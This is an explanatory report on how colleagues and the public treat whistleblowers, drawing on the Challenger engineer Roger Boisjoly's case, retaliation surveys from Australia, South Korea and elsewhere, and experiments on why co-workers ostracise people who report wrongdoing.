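# Whistleblowers shunned by colleagues and admired by the public

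## What whistleblowing and ostracism are, and what gap is meant

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation by someone who works there or used to. Whistleblowers often lose the goodwill of their colleagues, while large majorities of the public tell pollsters they approve of them. How far these reactions conflict depends on how one defines whistleblowing, mistreatment and approval. The question matters wherever outsiders depend on insiders for warnings, as they now do with AI companies.

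The engineer Roger Boisjoly experienced both reactions. He worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Six months before the Challenger launch of January 1986, he warned in a memo that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail and cost lives. On the eve of the launch, he and other engineers argued for hours against flying in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died. After Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission, colleagues and managers shunned him and he lost his space assignments, according to McDonough (2021), in *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*. His wife recalled in KERA News' *Remembering Roger Boisjoly* that a colleague said he would drop his kids on the Boisjolys' doorstep if they all lost their jobs. Outside the company, the National Space Society gave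 him an award for integrity and courage, NASA sent a certificate of appreciation, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, according to Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*.

The explosion had proved Boisjoly right before he testified, and few whistleblowers have such conclusive evidence.

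### Whistleblowing

Most researchers use the definition that two management scholars, Near and Miceli, gave in their 1985 article *Organizational Dissidence*. They define whistleblowing as present or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them.

A whistleblower must first be a current or former member of the organization. This includes a researcher who resigns and speaks up a month later, but excludes journalists and outside campaigners. Near and Miceli add that the person must lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who closes a fraudulent division does not qualify. They include auditors and others whose job is to report problems, though some people in such jobs dislike the label. For *Whistleblowing*, Kenny (2019) interviewed bank staff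 who had raised alarms, most of them in watchdog roles, and several told her they had only been doing their jobs.

The word "illegitimate" has a technical sense that comes from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation has the authority to do something when its members and society accept the act as appropriate. Near and Miceli's example is a firm that required employees to buy its products until they refused to accept the rule. An employee can therefore blow the whistle on a lawful practice, but suggesting a better way to do something that is clearly management's decision doesn't count. The whistleblower judges whether an act is illegitimate and may be wrong, and colleagues who look at the same facts may honestly see no problem. The European Union's whistleblower directive, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), is narrower. A "breach" must be unlawful under certain areas of EU law or defeat the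 purpose of those rules, and the person reporting it needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

Then there is the recipient. Complaining to a spouse does not count, because the spouse can do nothing. An internal report stays inside the organisation, whereas an external report goes to a regulator, the press or the public. Some scholars before 1985 held that only external reports were whistleblowing. Near and Miceli kept both, partly because either one shows the people responsible that somebody knows and means to stop them, and partly because nobody could find out how the two differ without studying both. Boisjoly made both kinds. His memo went to Thiokol's vice president of engineering. A little over two weeks after the explosion he testified to the commission behind closed doors, and a few days later he talked to a radio reporter on condition of anonymity. (The EU directive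 splits external reports again, and protects people who go public only under extra conditions, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the danger is imminent.)

Kenny defines a whistleblower more narrowly, as someone who speaks up *and* suffers retaliation for it. That is reasonable for a book about how people live through reprisals, but it can't be used to find out how often whistleblowers suffer, because by definition they all do. This report therefore keeps Near and Miceli's version, which leaves the question open.

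### Retaliation and ostracism

Retaliation is any harm that managers or colleagues do to a person because they reported. The EU directive similarly covers "any direct or indirect act or omission" that a report prompts and that may cause the reporter unjustified detriment. To ostracise someone at work is to ignore them, avoid them or leave them out, so the word "omission" is important here. For example, colleagues may not reply to the person's message, or may leave for lunch a few minutes early without them. The Centre for Free Expression, at a university in Toronto, describes colleagues who grow frightened to speak to the whistleblower or even to be seen with them. Their avoidance still counts as retaliation under the first definition, even if they wish the person well, because the harm must result from the report but need not be intended.

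Other forms of retaliation sit close by:

- Bullying is repeated hostile treatment, such as insults, rumours or deliberately pointless tasks. It shades into ostracism, and questionnaires about bullying commonly ask about exclusion as well, so survey figures do not always keep the two apart.

- Dismissal is a formal decision by the employer. It has a date and usually a letter.

- Blacklisting happens in the wider industry, among employers the whistleblower has never worked for. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) it means a sector-wide agreement, formal or informal, that may keep the person from finding work in that sector. Boisjoly believed that NASA had tried to do this to him, as he told the paper that later published the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). A looser kind needs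 no agreement at all. In The Conversation's *We need to protect the whistleblowers who save our skins*, it takes only a human-resources manager who searches for an applicant's name online.

In *Don't Blow the Whistle!*, Martin (2025) ranks ostracism by managers and co-workers, which may sound like the mildest reprisal, among the hardest to bear emotionally because relationships matter so much to wellbeing. Martin has spent decades with Whistleblowers Australia, a volunteer group, and has talked with hundreds of whistleblowers. He warns that the people who contact the group are not a representative sample, since those whose reports went smoothly have no reason to call. His experience is therefore good evidence of how ostracism feels, but a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

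Ostracism also doesn't fit the usual account of retaliation well. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the practice and then whether to punish the whistleblower. Shunning can happen without that last decision, because ten colleagues can each start eating somewhere else for their own reasons, without anyone deciding anything on the organisation's behalf.

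This is much of why the law handles ostracism poorly. Some law does cover it on paper. Article 19 of the EU directive lists "coercion, intimidation, harassment or ostracism" among the forms of retaliation that member states must prohibit, separately from dismissal and demotion. American judges have been more sceptical. The leading case, Burlington Northern v. White, concerned a railway worker who had complained of sex discrimination, so it is not a whistleblowing case in the ordinary sense, but the problem is the same. The U.S. Supreme Court (2006) held that retaliation need not be an employment decision to be unlawful, as long as it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. That test is broad, but the Court wrote that a supervisor who does not invite an employee to lunch has normally committed only a "petty slight", and it cited a legal treatise's view that snubbing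 by supervisors and co-workers gives no grounds for a claim. It made an exception for exclusion from a weekly training lunch that matters to the employee's advancement.

Leaving someone out of lunch is not an employment decision, and even where a court does not require one, a single missed lunch looks trivial. The harm comes from repetition. A claimant would have to show that dozens of small exclusions add up, that the report caused them, and that the employer is responsible for them, even though each colleague has an innocent explanation and no duty to be sociable.

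Shunning is also harder to remedy than a demotion. After Boisjoly's superior at Thiokol, Allan McDonald, became the first to tell the commission about the engineers' objections, the company demoted him. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that members of Congress then threatened to see that Thiokol never got another NASA contract if it punished McDonald or the other engineers, and that Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. The Los Angeles Times wrote that disclosure left McDonald isolated and destroyed his career. The later account looks more reliable on his career, since its reporter had interviewed him, but the two need not conflict on his isolation. The threat also covered Boisjoly, as one of the other engineers, but it could not make his colleagues sit with him.

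### The approval gap

The approval gap is the difference between how colleagues and the distant public judge or treat a person for the same disclosure. Colleagues here are people of similar rank in the same team or organisation, not managers. The distant public are people with no tie to the whistleblower, the accused or the organisation. A Thiokol engineer's view of Boisjoly can fairly be compared with a schoolteacher's view of Boisjoly, but not with the schoolteacher's view of "whistleblowers" in general, because the schoolteacher may then imagine someone brave and obviously right.

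The gap can be one of attitude, meaning what people say, or of conduct, meaning what they do.

| | Attitude | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Do they say the report was right? | Do they still talk to, help and work with the person? |
| Distant public | Do they say the report was right? | Would they hire the person, give money or help in some other way? |

A gap in attitude is a difference between the two entries in the first column, and a gap in conduct is a difference between the two in the second. The familiar contrast between whistleblowers being shunned at work and admired by the public compares diagonal entries, what colleagues do and what the public says. That comparison can show a large gap even when the two groups do not differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people in both groups say they approve of a certain disclosure and 30% would keep having lunch with the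 person who made it. Comparing the public's stated approval with colleagues' conduct gives a gap of 50 points, which comes entirely from the usual difference between what people say and what they do.

The same person could admire whistleblowers in general and shun one at work. Suppose an accountant tells a pollster that people who expose fraud deserve praise. A week later, the woman at the next desk reports their manager over false invoices. The accountant thinks she is probably right, and he would still sincerely give the pollster the same answer. But he has a project with the manager, expects investigators to go through his own files, and doesn't know what to say to his colleague, so he starts taking lunch half an hour later to avoid her.

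An opinion piece in HuffPost says that admiration for whistleblowers rarely extends "to the worker beside us", then advises sympathetic colleagues to tell the whistleblower they care but keep their distance if necessary. Anyone who followed that advice to the letter would approve of the whistleblower while ostracising them in practice.

The public's conduct is harder to observe, because strangers have no daily contact with whistleblowers to withdraw. The available evidence concerns more demanding kinds of support, and it is unfavourable. According to the article in The Conversation, people celebrate whistleblowers' bravery but do little for those who then struggle for years. Sonja Cleary, an Australian nursing academic who wrote her doctoral thesis on nurse whistleblowers, told Fedele, in *Blowing the whistle*, that future employers may admire such nurses as heroes and still wonder, "would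 they do this in my organisation?" Both are observations by people who know the field, not measurements, but they suggest that the public's words and deeds may differ as much as those of the colleagues in the table.

### Loyalty to whom

Colleagues who turn on a whistleblower tend to call them disloyal, which can mean at least three things. Loyalty to colleagues means not endangering them. Loyalty to the organisation means protecting its income, its reputation and its managers' authority. A person can also be loyal to the organisation's stated purpose, which for a hospital is caring for patients and for a space programme includes bringing the crew home.

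A report can breach one of these and serve another. Thiokol's contract with NASA was worth $800 million and was up for renewal in the year of the disaster. The remark about children on the doorstep makes sense against that background, because whoever said it was talking about his job and need not have thought Boisjoly was wrong about the seals. Nurses face a similar division. Cleary describes them as very loyal to the hospital and the medical team, willing to question both from the inside, and slow to go outside. Toni Hoffman, who ran an intensive care unit in Queensland, went to a member of parliament after the hospital ignored her complaints about a surgeon whose patients were dying. She won a national award as a local hero in 2006, and she recalls that fellow nurses as well as management undermined her.

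Whistleblowers often feel that they have been loyal all along. Marianna Fotaki, who has studied them, found that they were often among the most loyal staff and could not understand why they were threatened, according to Warwick Business School's *Whistleblowers are vital so why are they hated so much*. One explanation is that they and their critics are thinking of loyalty to different things. The philosopher Ronald Duska went further, arguing in 1985 that employers have no right to demand any loyalty from employees, according to EBSCO's overview of the subject. If Duska is right, a company has no grounds for calling a whistleblower a traitor, but his argument does not answer the complaint of a colleague who did nothing wrong and has a mortgage to pay.

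The effect of a report also depends on who receives it. If Thiokol's managers had acted on Boisjoly's memo in 1985, it would have protected the crew, the company and his colleagues' jobs. By the time he told the commission much the same facts about the seals, the crew was dead, and his testimony put the company and its workforce at risk.

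## How often colleagues and managers punish whistleblowers

Researchers have tried since at least 1980 to measure how many whistleblowers are mistreated, as Boisjoly was when his colleagues shunned him. Their estimates range from about one in five to nearly all. The estimates differ mostly because researchers asked different people and counted different things as mistreatment. When they asked about managers and colleagues separately, they usually found that managers treated whistleblowers worse.

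### The Australian surveys

The best-known figures come from Whistling While They Work, a research project led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University. In 2006 and 2007, his team surveyed 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies, and 7,663 replied. Only 22% of the whistleblowers among them said managers or co-workers had treated them badly. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007), which helped fund the research, said this disproved the "age-old adage" that peers shun and torment most public-sector whistleblowers.

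In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Smith and Brown (2008) analysed responses from 877 people who had reported matters of public interest, such as corruption or maladministration. They excluded staff whose job is to report problems and people whose complaint concerned their own employment. Respondents rated how managers and co-workers had each treated them because of the report, on a scale from extremely well to extremely badly. Of the 877, 18% said managers had treated them badly and 9% said co-workers had. Both figures include the roughly 5% who said they were treated badly by both groups, and only 4% reported bad treatment by co-workers alone.

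About 32% said that co-workers had treated them well because they reported, more than three times the share who said co-workers had treated them badly. Forty-six percent noticed no change in how either co-workers or managers treated them.

Nobody who had left the agency could take part, though, and the people managers treat worst are probably the most likely to leave. In Queensland, 6.4% of public servants had left during the survey's two years. To estimate how much this could matter, Smith and Brown assumed that 24% of leavers were whistleblowers, twice the rate among those who stayed, and that all of them had been treated badly. For every 1,000 staff who stayed, there would then be 120 whistleblowers, 26 of whom were treated badly, and about 15 more who had left. That makes 41 out of 135, or about 30%. Smith and Brown considered these assumptions too pessimistic and concluded that at least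 70% of whistleblowers do not feel that anyone deliberately made them suffer. The calculation leaves out the two-thirds of public servants who never returned the survey, and nobody knows how the whistleblowers among them were treated.

Smith and Brown asked 224 case-handlers and 304 managers how their organisations treated whistleblowers, using a scale on which 3 means no differently and a higher score means worse. Both groups said co-workers treated whistleblowers worse than management did. Case-handlers rated management at 3.2 and co-workers at 3.4. Managers rated management at 2.8, slightly better than neutral, and co-workers at 3.3. Whistleblowers in the staff survey rated the two almost the same, with management at 2.8 and co-workers at 2.7.

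Among case-handlers, 41% thought that management treated whistleblowers badly overall, compared with 21% of managers. Managers have an obvious interest in blaming the workforce, and case-handlers have less of one, though the cases that reach case-handlers may explain their view. Among case-handlers and managers with direct experience of reprisals, 57% had come across ostracism at least once, almost as many as had come across threats or harassment. Whistleblowers themselves, however, are better placed than either group to say who harmed them.

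The team also ran an "internal witness survey" of people in 15 of the agencies who had reported wrongdoing or given information about it. These people had fared much worse. Of the 139 who met the same definition of a whistleblower, 60% said managers had treated them badly and 30% said co-workers had. Those who suffered reprisals usually listed more than one kind, and 6.7 on average. About 28% of the whistleblowers said colleagues had ostracised them, and roughly as many reported heavy scrutiny of their work. Employers had sacked 6% and demoted 4%.

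Smith and Brown then asked the whistleblowers who had suffered reprisals to name those mainly responsible. In 65% of cases they named managers but not colleagues, in 25% both, and in 7% colleagues but not managers. So when colleagues retaliated, managers usually did too. Smith and Brown suggest that colleagues may need a manager's open or tacit permission before they retaliate.

The answers about who was mainly responsible probably understate what colleagues did. About 42% of the people who suffered reprisals listed ostracism by colleagues, but only 32% counted co-workers among those mainly responsible. So at least one in ten were shunned by colleagues but put the main blame on someone else, which is understandable if a manager was threatening their job at the same time.

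In the staff survey, 13% of whistleblowers treated badly only by co-workers said they would be unlikely to report again, compared with 26% of those treated badly only by managers and 41% of those treated badly by both. The low first figure seems to conflict with Martin's view that ostracism is among the hardest reprisals to bear, but the group treated badly only by co-workers contained just 61 people, all of whom had stayed in the job.

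### The second Australian study

A decade later Brown led a larger study that included companies and charities as well as public bodies. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports on 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 5,055 had reported wrongdoing. Of those who reported, 42% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and compliance staff, who receive such reports, described cases in which somebody else had reported, and saw mistreatment in 34% of them, though the two groups were not describing the same cases.

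Griffith University led its press release with a higher number, saying that more than 80% of whistleblowers face negative repercussions. The exact figure, 81.6%, is the share who suffered at least one informal repercussion, such as isolation, stress or a drop in their own work because of the time and disruption involved. It is a fair measure of how many people find reporting difficult, but it isn't a rate of retaliation, because the stress could come from the wrongdoing itself. A nurse who lost sleep after discovering that a doctor was falsifying records would count, even if everyone at the hospital then treated her kindly. Formal repercussions, such as dismissal, demotion or a poor appraisal, affected 48.8%.

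Despite the difference between the 22% and 42% figures, Brown said that mistreatment in the public sector appeared to have changed little since the first study. He was writing in *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, an article for the newsletter of IBAC, an anti-corruption agency in the state of Victoria. The later study counted a wider range of people. About a third of its reports concerned only personal or workplace grievances, such as bullying, and nearly half mixed a grievance with a matter of public interest. An employee who reports a supervisor for bullying, and is still bullied afterwards, may well say that management treated them badly for reporting. Mistreatment was most common in the mixed cases, where managers and compliance staff thought the reporter had suffered it in 54% of those they described. A quarter of the reporters were describing a previous employer,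 so the later study also included some people who had left their jobs, a group the earlier study missed.

The sample probably also lowers the figure, because most of the 46 organisations already had a strong interest in handling whistleblowing well. Brown and colleagues warn that the organisations are probably not representative.

Managers again treated reporters worse than colleagues did. Reporters who said that nobody had assessed the risks to them fared worst. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very good, their treatment by management scored 2.5 on average, and their treatment by colleagues scored 3.3, still slightly better than neutral.

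Brown et al. also looked for features of a case that predict mistreatment, and managers and colleagues seem to respond to different ones. According to the people who reported wrongdoing, the wrongdoer's seniority was the strongest predictor of mistreatment by managers (a coefficient of 0.25) but barely predicted mistreatment by colleagues (0.01). The number of people involved in the wrongdoing mattered more for colleagues (0.16) than for managers (0.07). Colleagues, but not managers, treated staff better if reporting was part of their job. Together, the features accounted for 23% of the variation in how managers behaved and only 6% for colleagues.

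### External whistleblowers in South Korea

By far the highest figures for punishment by colleagues come from South Korea. For *External Whistleblowers’ Experiences of Workplace Bullying by Superiors and Colleagues*, Park, Bjørkelo and Blenkinsopp (2018) searched newspaper databases from 1992 to 2013 for people who had disclosed wrongdoing to the media or the authorities. They traced 143 of them through former colleagues, campaign groups and press articles. Half had quit shortly before or after blowing the whistle, and the researchers excluded them because they wanted to study what happened to people who stayed. Over the next three years they got answers from all the other 72, sometimes by visiting them.

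The questionnaire listed 24 hostile acts, 13 by superiors and 11 by colleagues, and asked how often each had happened over six months. The most common was being "ignored or excluded" by colleagues, which had happened at least once to 97.2% of the whistleblowers and, on average, between one and three times a week. Gossip and rumours came next, at 93.1%. The most frequent act by superiors was excessive monitoring of the person's work, at 87.5%. Colleagues were about as hostile as superiors on average across all the acts (3.15 and 3.05 on a five-point scale), so the two-to-one pattern from Australia does not appear here.

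Whistleblowers who were bullied more by superiors also tended to be bullied more by colleagues. When the score for bullying by superiors was one point higher, the score for bullying by colleagues was on average 0.862 points higher, with the support the person had received held constant. The model explained about three-quarters of the variation in bullying by colleagues, and bullying by superiors accounted for nearly all of that. Colleagues who understood why the person had reported bullied them slightly less often. Support from the government or campaign groups made no detectable difference.

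Park and colleagues conclude that bullying by superiors may provoke colleagues to join in, or at least make them feel permitted to. This fits the Australian finding that colleagues rarely retaliate without a manager, but the coefficient is weaker evidence for it than its size suggests. Each respondent rated both groups at the same sitting, and someone who remembers that period as miserable will tend to rate everyone harshly, which would link the two scores even if neither group influenced the other. Threats of violence and withholding information also appeared in both lists of acts. The influence could also run the other way, with a manager bullying someone the team had already shunned.

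The 97.2% figure describes people who had gone outside the organisation, been named in newspapers and then returned to work among the people they had exposed. Ostracism seems to be nearly universal for them. Of the 72, 38 eventually left because of what followed their disclosure. The figure is weak evidence of what happens to an accounts clerk who raises a problem with her manager without anyone else hearing about it.

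### An advice line and the wider workforce

Whistleblowers who seek help fall somewhere between these groups. The British charity Public Concern at Work and its academic partner, the University of Greenwich, analysed notes on 1,000 people who called the charity's advice line in 2009 and 2010. Of these callers, 40% mentioned a response from management, feared or actual, and 20% mentioned one from co-workers. Among callers who had already raised their concern, about 32% described an actual reprisal by management after their first attempt, and 20% described one by co-workers. Most of the co-worker reprisals were informal, meaning bullying, harassment or ostracism. In most of the others, a colleague had lodged a grievance or an accusation against the whistleblower.

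The charity says that these callers are not a representative sample, and neither are the people who contact Martin's group. That should push the rates up. But nobody asked the callers a standard list of questions, and when callers didn't mention co-workers, the researchers assumed there had been no response worth mentioning, which pushes the rates down. Only four callers described support from co-workers after their first attempt, whereas a third of whistleblowers in the Australian staff survey said that co-workers had treated them well.

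Surveys of the general workforce avoid this problem, and recent ones mostly give retaliation rates near half. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics (2024) surveyed over 12,000 workers in 16 countries, and 46% of those who had raised a concern said they had suffered retaliation or some personal disadvantage, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*.

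National results from the same survey differ a good deal. The British figure was 29%, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. Ireland's was 42%, down from 52% in 2021, according to The Irish Times' *Men more likely than women to speak up over ethical concerns* (2024). Some of the difference may be chance. If a quarter of the 753 people in the British sample had noticed misconduct, as in the survey as a whole, only about 120 would have raised a concern, and the margin of error would be around eight points.

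None of these headline rates separates retaliation by colleagues from retaliation by managers. The best hint comes from a later analysis by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024). Where managers seldom discouraged people from speaking up, 22% of those who reported experienced retaliation, compared with 59% where managers often did. As in Korea, the same people answered both questions, and someone who has suffered retaliation will be more likely to say that managers discourage reports.

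The newest survey, Ombudsman New Zealand's *Protected disclosure survey report* (2026), is also one of the smallest. Pollsters questioned 1,018 New Zealanders in April 2026, and 87 said they had at some time disclosed serious wrongdoing at work. Of those 87, 56% had problems as a result. Because the survey covered the whole population and also asked about previous workplaces, it could include people who had lost their jobs.

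The Australian result of 2007 had an American precedent. In 1980 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed staff whose employers knew that they had reported waste or illegality. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that 55% believed nothing had happened to them as a result and about 11% said that management had given them credit. In the private sector, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the US retaliation rate at 44%, up from 22% in 2013. It is doubtful that treatment really became twice as bad in so short a time. The organisation has since revised its questions on retaliation and gives no global trend from before 2020.

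### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the main figures. A dash means the study gives no usable figure. The Korean entries are minimums because each counts only the most common act.

| Study | Whistleblowers counted | Badly treated by managers | Badly treated by colleagues | By either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Brown, staff survey | 877 public servants still in their agencies | 18% | 9% | 22% |
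| Smith and Brown, internal witness survey | 139 people in 15 of those agencies | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Brown and colleagues | About 5,000 staff in 46 organisations | – | – | 42% |
| Public Concern at Work | 868 callers who had raised a concern | 32% | 20% | – |
| Park and colleagues | 72 external whistleblowers who had stayed | 88% | 97% | – |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees in 42 countries who had reported | – | – | 46% |
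| Ombudsman New Zealand | 87 members of the public | – | – | 56% |

Smith and Brown's two surveys best show how much the sample matters, because both cover the same 15 agencies. About 22% of whistleblowers in those agencies reported bad treatment in the staff survey, almost exactly the figure for all 118 agencies, compared with 65% in the internal witness survey.

Both findings can be accurate. If the staff survey is right, 220 of every 1,000 whistleblowers in these agencies have suffered bad treatment and 780 have not. Another survey might reach 20% of the 220 but only 3% of the 780, because people with a bad story are easier to find and keener to tell it. About two-thirds of its respondents, 44 out of 67, would then have suffered bad treatment. The 20% and 3% are invented, but if selection alone explains the difference between the findings, badly treated whistleblowers must have been six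 or seven times as likely as the others to end up in the internal witness survey. A search of newspaper archives could easily over-represent them even more.

The rate for colleagues varies just as much, from 9% to 30%, but managers do about twice as much of the harm as colleagues in both surveys. The staff survey is the better guide to the rate for people who report and keep their jobs, because it didn't rely on whistleblowers coming forward. On that evidence, colleagues treat roughly one in ten of them badly. The true figure is probably somewhat higher when people who left are included, but mistreatment by colleagues would be the usual outcome only under an extreme assumption about those people.

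The wording of the question matters almost as much. "Treated badly", "retaliation", "problems" and "repercussions" are different questions, and the Australian and New Zealand study got 42% for "treated badly" and over 80% for "repercussions". A person whose colleagues stopped asking them to lunch might say their treatment was "the same" and still tick "ignored or excluded". The broad questions may therefore miss some ostracism, while the Korean list would count a single snub in six months.

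Many colleagues also never learn who made a report, so they can't shun that person for it. The American survey of 1980 counted only people whose identity had come out, and newspapers had revealed who the Korean whistleblowers were. The Australian staff survey counted people whether or not their identity had come out, so its 9% measures how often reporting leads to trouble with colleagues. Colleagues must turn on people they know to be whistleblowers more often than that if many of the reports stayed confidential. The rate for known whistleblowers is the one to compare with public approval, because the public is reacting to someone it knows has blown the whistle.

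Some figures are misleading because they use the wrong denominator. Ombudsman New Zealand's *Ombudsman survey participants raise job losses, bullying and harassment*, which announced the 2026 results, reported that around a third of whistleblowers claimed to have lost their jobs. The survey's figure was 29% of the 48 people who had experienced problems, which is 14 people, or 16% of the 87 who made a disclosure. The 40% who reported bullying or harassment by staff or managers is also a share of those 48 people, and amounts to about 22% of all disclosers.

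Other surveys count witnesses along with victims. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 40% of board members but 16% of employees said that they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for a report. If ten board members see the same whistleblower punished, all ten can answer yes. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* says that perceived reprisal for whistleblowing in the US federal workforce rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. Those are shares of all the employees who answered, most of whom had reported nothing, so they don't show what share of whistleblowers faced reprisal.

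The difference between internal and external reports may also explain some of the gap between Korea and Australia. Park and colleagues cite an earlier American study in which external whistleblowers experienced 10 to 15 percentage points more retaliation than internal ones. Going outside may provoke some of it, but retaliation often comes first. Most external whistleblowers report internally first, and Brown and colleagues note that bad treatment can push people to go public. Even adding 15 points to the 9% or 30% of Australian whistleblowers who reported bad treatment from co-workers would leave the figure far below Korea's 97%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the press coverage, the low bar for counting an act as retaliation, and conditions in Korean workplaces. A study of 72 people with no comparison group cannot show how much each contributed.

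## Why colleagues shun someone who reports wrongdoing

Surveys can count the whistleblowers whose colleagues turned on them, but they seldom show why it happened, because researchers rarely ask the people who do the shunning. They also leave unclear whether the shunning began before or after the report. In *If You Can't Join 'Em, Report 'Em*, Spoelma, Chawla and Ellis surveyed employees over time and ran a laboratory study, and found that people whose teammates had ostracised them were more willing to blow the whistle. Team members usually have good reason to keep quiet because they rely on one another for company and help, but Spoelma and colleagues argue that someone whose team already excludes them has less to lose. Some whistleblowers who report in surveys that colleagues avoid them may therefore have been outsiders before they reported any wrongdoing.

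Experiments largely avoid this problem, because participants know little about the whistleblower beyond what the researchers tell them. The experiments bear on five explanations for shunning. Colleagues may see the report as disloyal, or fear that the whistleblower will report them next. They may feel that the whistleblower's conduct makes their own silence look wrong. They may be copying their managers, or worried about being seen with the whistleblower. Or they may think the report threatens pay or standing that they share.

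### Disloyalty

*The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (Meral, Heerdink and van Kleef, 2025) reviews research on teams that use exclusion as an informal punishment for unethical behaviour. If colleagues see reporting as a betrayal, they may be punishing the whistleblower in the same way for what they consider a worse offence. Researchers could test this by asking people how they would treat a thief and how they would treat the person who reported the thief.

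*Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers* (Curtis, Robertson, Cockrell and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with paid online participants, roughly 250 in one and 220 in the other. Participants imagined learning of a theft at work and then of a colleague's report about it. They said how moral they found each act, how likeable they found each person, and how willing they would be to ostracise each one. In both experiments they were more willing to ostracise the whistleblower than the thief. Their moral judgment of an act predicted how much they liked the person who did it, which in turn predicted whether they would shun that person.

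In one experiment, researchers varied whether company policy on the theft was clear or ambiguous, and whether other employees behaved like the thief. Both changes affected participants' moral judgments and how much they liked the thief and the whistleblower, which in turn affected how willing they were to ostracise each of them. Clear policy plausibly matters because a report is easier to justify when the company clearly forbids the act.

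The other experiment varied the company's policy on whistleblowing and whether other employees reported wrongdoing. The policy changed how participants judged the report, and *Who Gets Stitches?* (Sommerfeldt, 2021) summarises the result as less ostracism where policy supported whistleblowing. The other employees' behaviour made no detectable difference to participants' moral judgments. Neither change affected how they judged the theft. A clear company rule can apparently make reporting look more acceptable, but it did not remove the general preference for the thief.

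That preference shows that people can hold a report against someone even when they themselves had no part in the wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence that they do so out of loyalty. Someone may disapprove of a report because getting a person fired over a theft seems harsh, or because they suspect the whistleblower's motives. The two people also pose different risks to a colleague, since the thief in such a story takes from the employer, whereas the whistleblower has shown a willingness to report a co-worker.

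### Fear of being reported next

Colleagues may avoid a whistleblower to protect themselves, without wanting to punish anyone. The best evidence for this comes from *Nobody Likes a Rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2012), in which 192 students played a game for real money.

Twelve players at a time began in anonymous groups of three. The game lasted nine rounds, and each round went as follows:

1. The computer gave each player a random number of points between 0 and 300. The other members of the group could see the number.

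2. Each player stated how many points they had received. The computer paid them whatever they stated, so lying was profitable.

3. Members saw one another's statements, and anyone who saw a lie could report the group.

4. If at least one member reported, the computer fined everyone in the group who had overstated. The fine was three times the amount of the overstatement.

For example, a player who received 100 points and claimed 250 would earn 250 if nobody reported and lose 200 if somebody did. Lying did not reduce the other players' earnings and reporting earned nothing, so nobody had a financial reason to report. Players who had lied had a good reason not to report, because they would be fined too.

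After the third and sixth rounds, the computer randomly removed one member from each full group. For half the students, it then placed the removed players in groups at random. For the other half, the remaining members voted on who could join, and a single veto kept an applicant out of that group. Voters saw the applicant's average claim over the last three rounds and whether the applicant had reported anyone or been fined. Players whom no group accepted earned nothing for the next three rounds. About half of those removed after the third round found no group.

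Members vetoed 70% of applicants who had reported liars and 48% of those who had not. They vetoed probable liars, whose average claims were suspiciously high, 30% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else.

Members who had not lied in the last three rounds showed the same pattern. This is surprising, because a veto could lower their earnings and a report could not. A group of two could claim at most 225 points each, so an honest member would earn about 112 points a round on average, compared with 150 in a full group. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest players expected to be tempted later and preferred not to be grouped with someone who would report them. This is plausible, because only 19% of the players in this version never lied in all nine rounds, so many of those who looked honest at the time of a vote probably lied at some point.

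Disloyalty explains these vetoes less well, because most of the people voting on an applicant had not been in that applicant's group, so the applicant had not betrayed them. They could still have taken the report as a sign of bad character, even though they knew neither the applicant nor the people the applicant had reported.

The vote changed behaviour throughout the game:

| | Computer placed players at random | Groups chose their members |
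|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that were too high | 35% | 53% |
| How often players reported when they saw a lie | 32% | 17% |
| Share of lies that led to a fine | 56% | 24% |
| Players who never reported anyone | 28% | 53% |
| Groups where everyone lied every time, rounds 4 to 9 | None | About 20% |

Reuben and Stephenson think the fall from 32% to 17% came mainly from sorting, rather than from honest people becoming less willing to report. When groups chose their members, liars tended to end up with other liars, and liars rarely report because reporting would get them fined too. Honest players saw fewer lies, so they had fewer chances to report. As evidence, the researchers found that honest players' readiness to report rose with the size of the lie by about as much in both versions. They also calculated that if the same players had been grouped at random and kept their habits, only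 4% of groups would have been wholly dishonest, compared with the fifth that actually were.

Sorting clearly happened, but it may not account for the whole fall. The comparison of honest players rests on changes in each person's behaviour from round to round, so it leaves out everyone who never reported, including anyone whom the prospect of a vote had silenced completely. Behaviour also differed before the first vote, when no sorting could have taken place. In the first three rounds, 52% of statements were too high where players knew a vote was coming, compared with 34% where they did not. Players expecting a vote also reported slightly less often, even though there were more lies to report, presumably because some expected reporting to count against them in the vote.

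Players who reported more often earned less when groups chose their members, although the estimate is imprecise. When the computer chose the members, reporting made no clear difference to earnings.

### Avoiding the whistleblower at an imagined job

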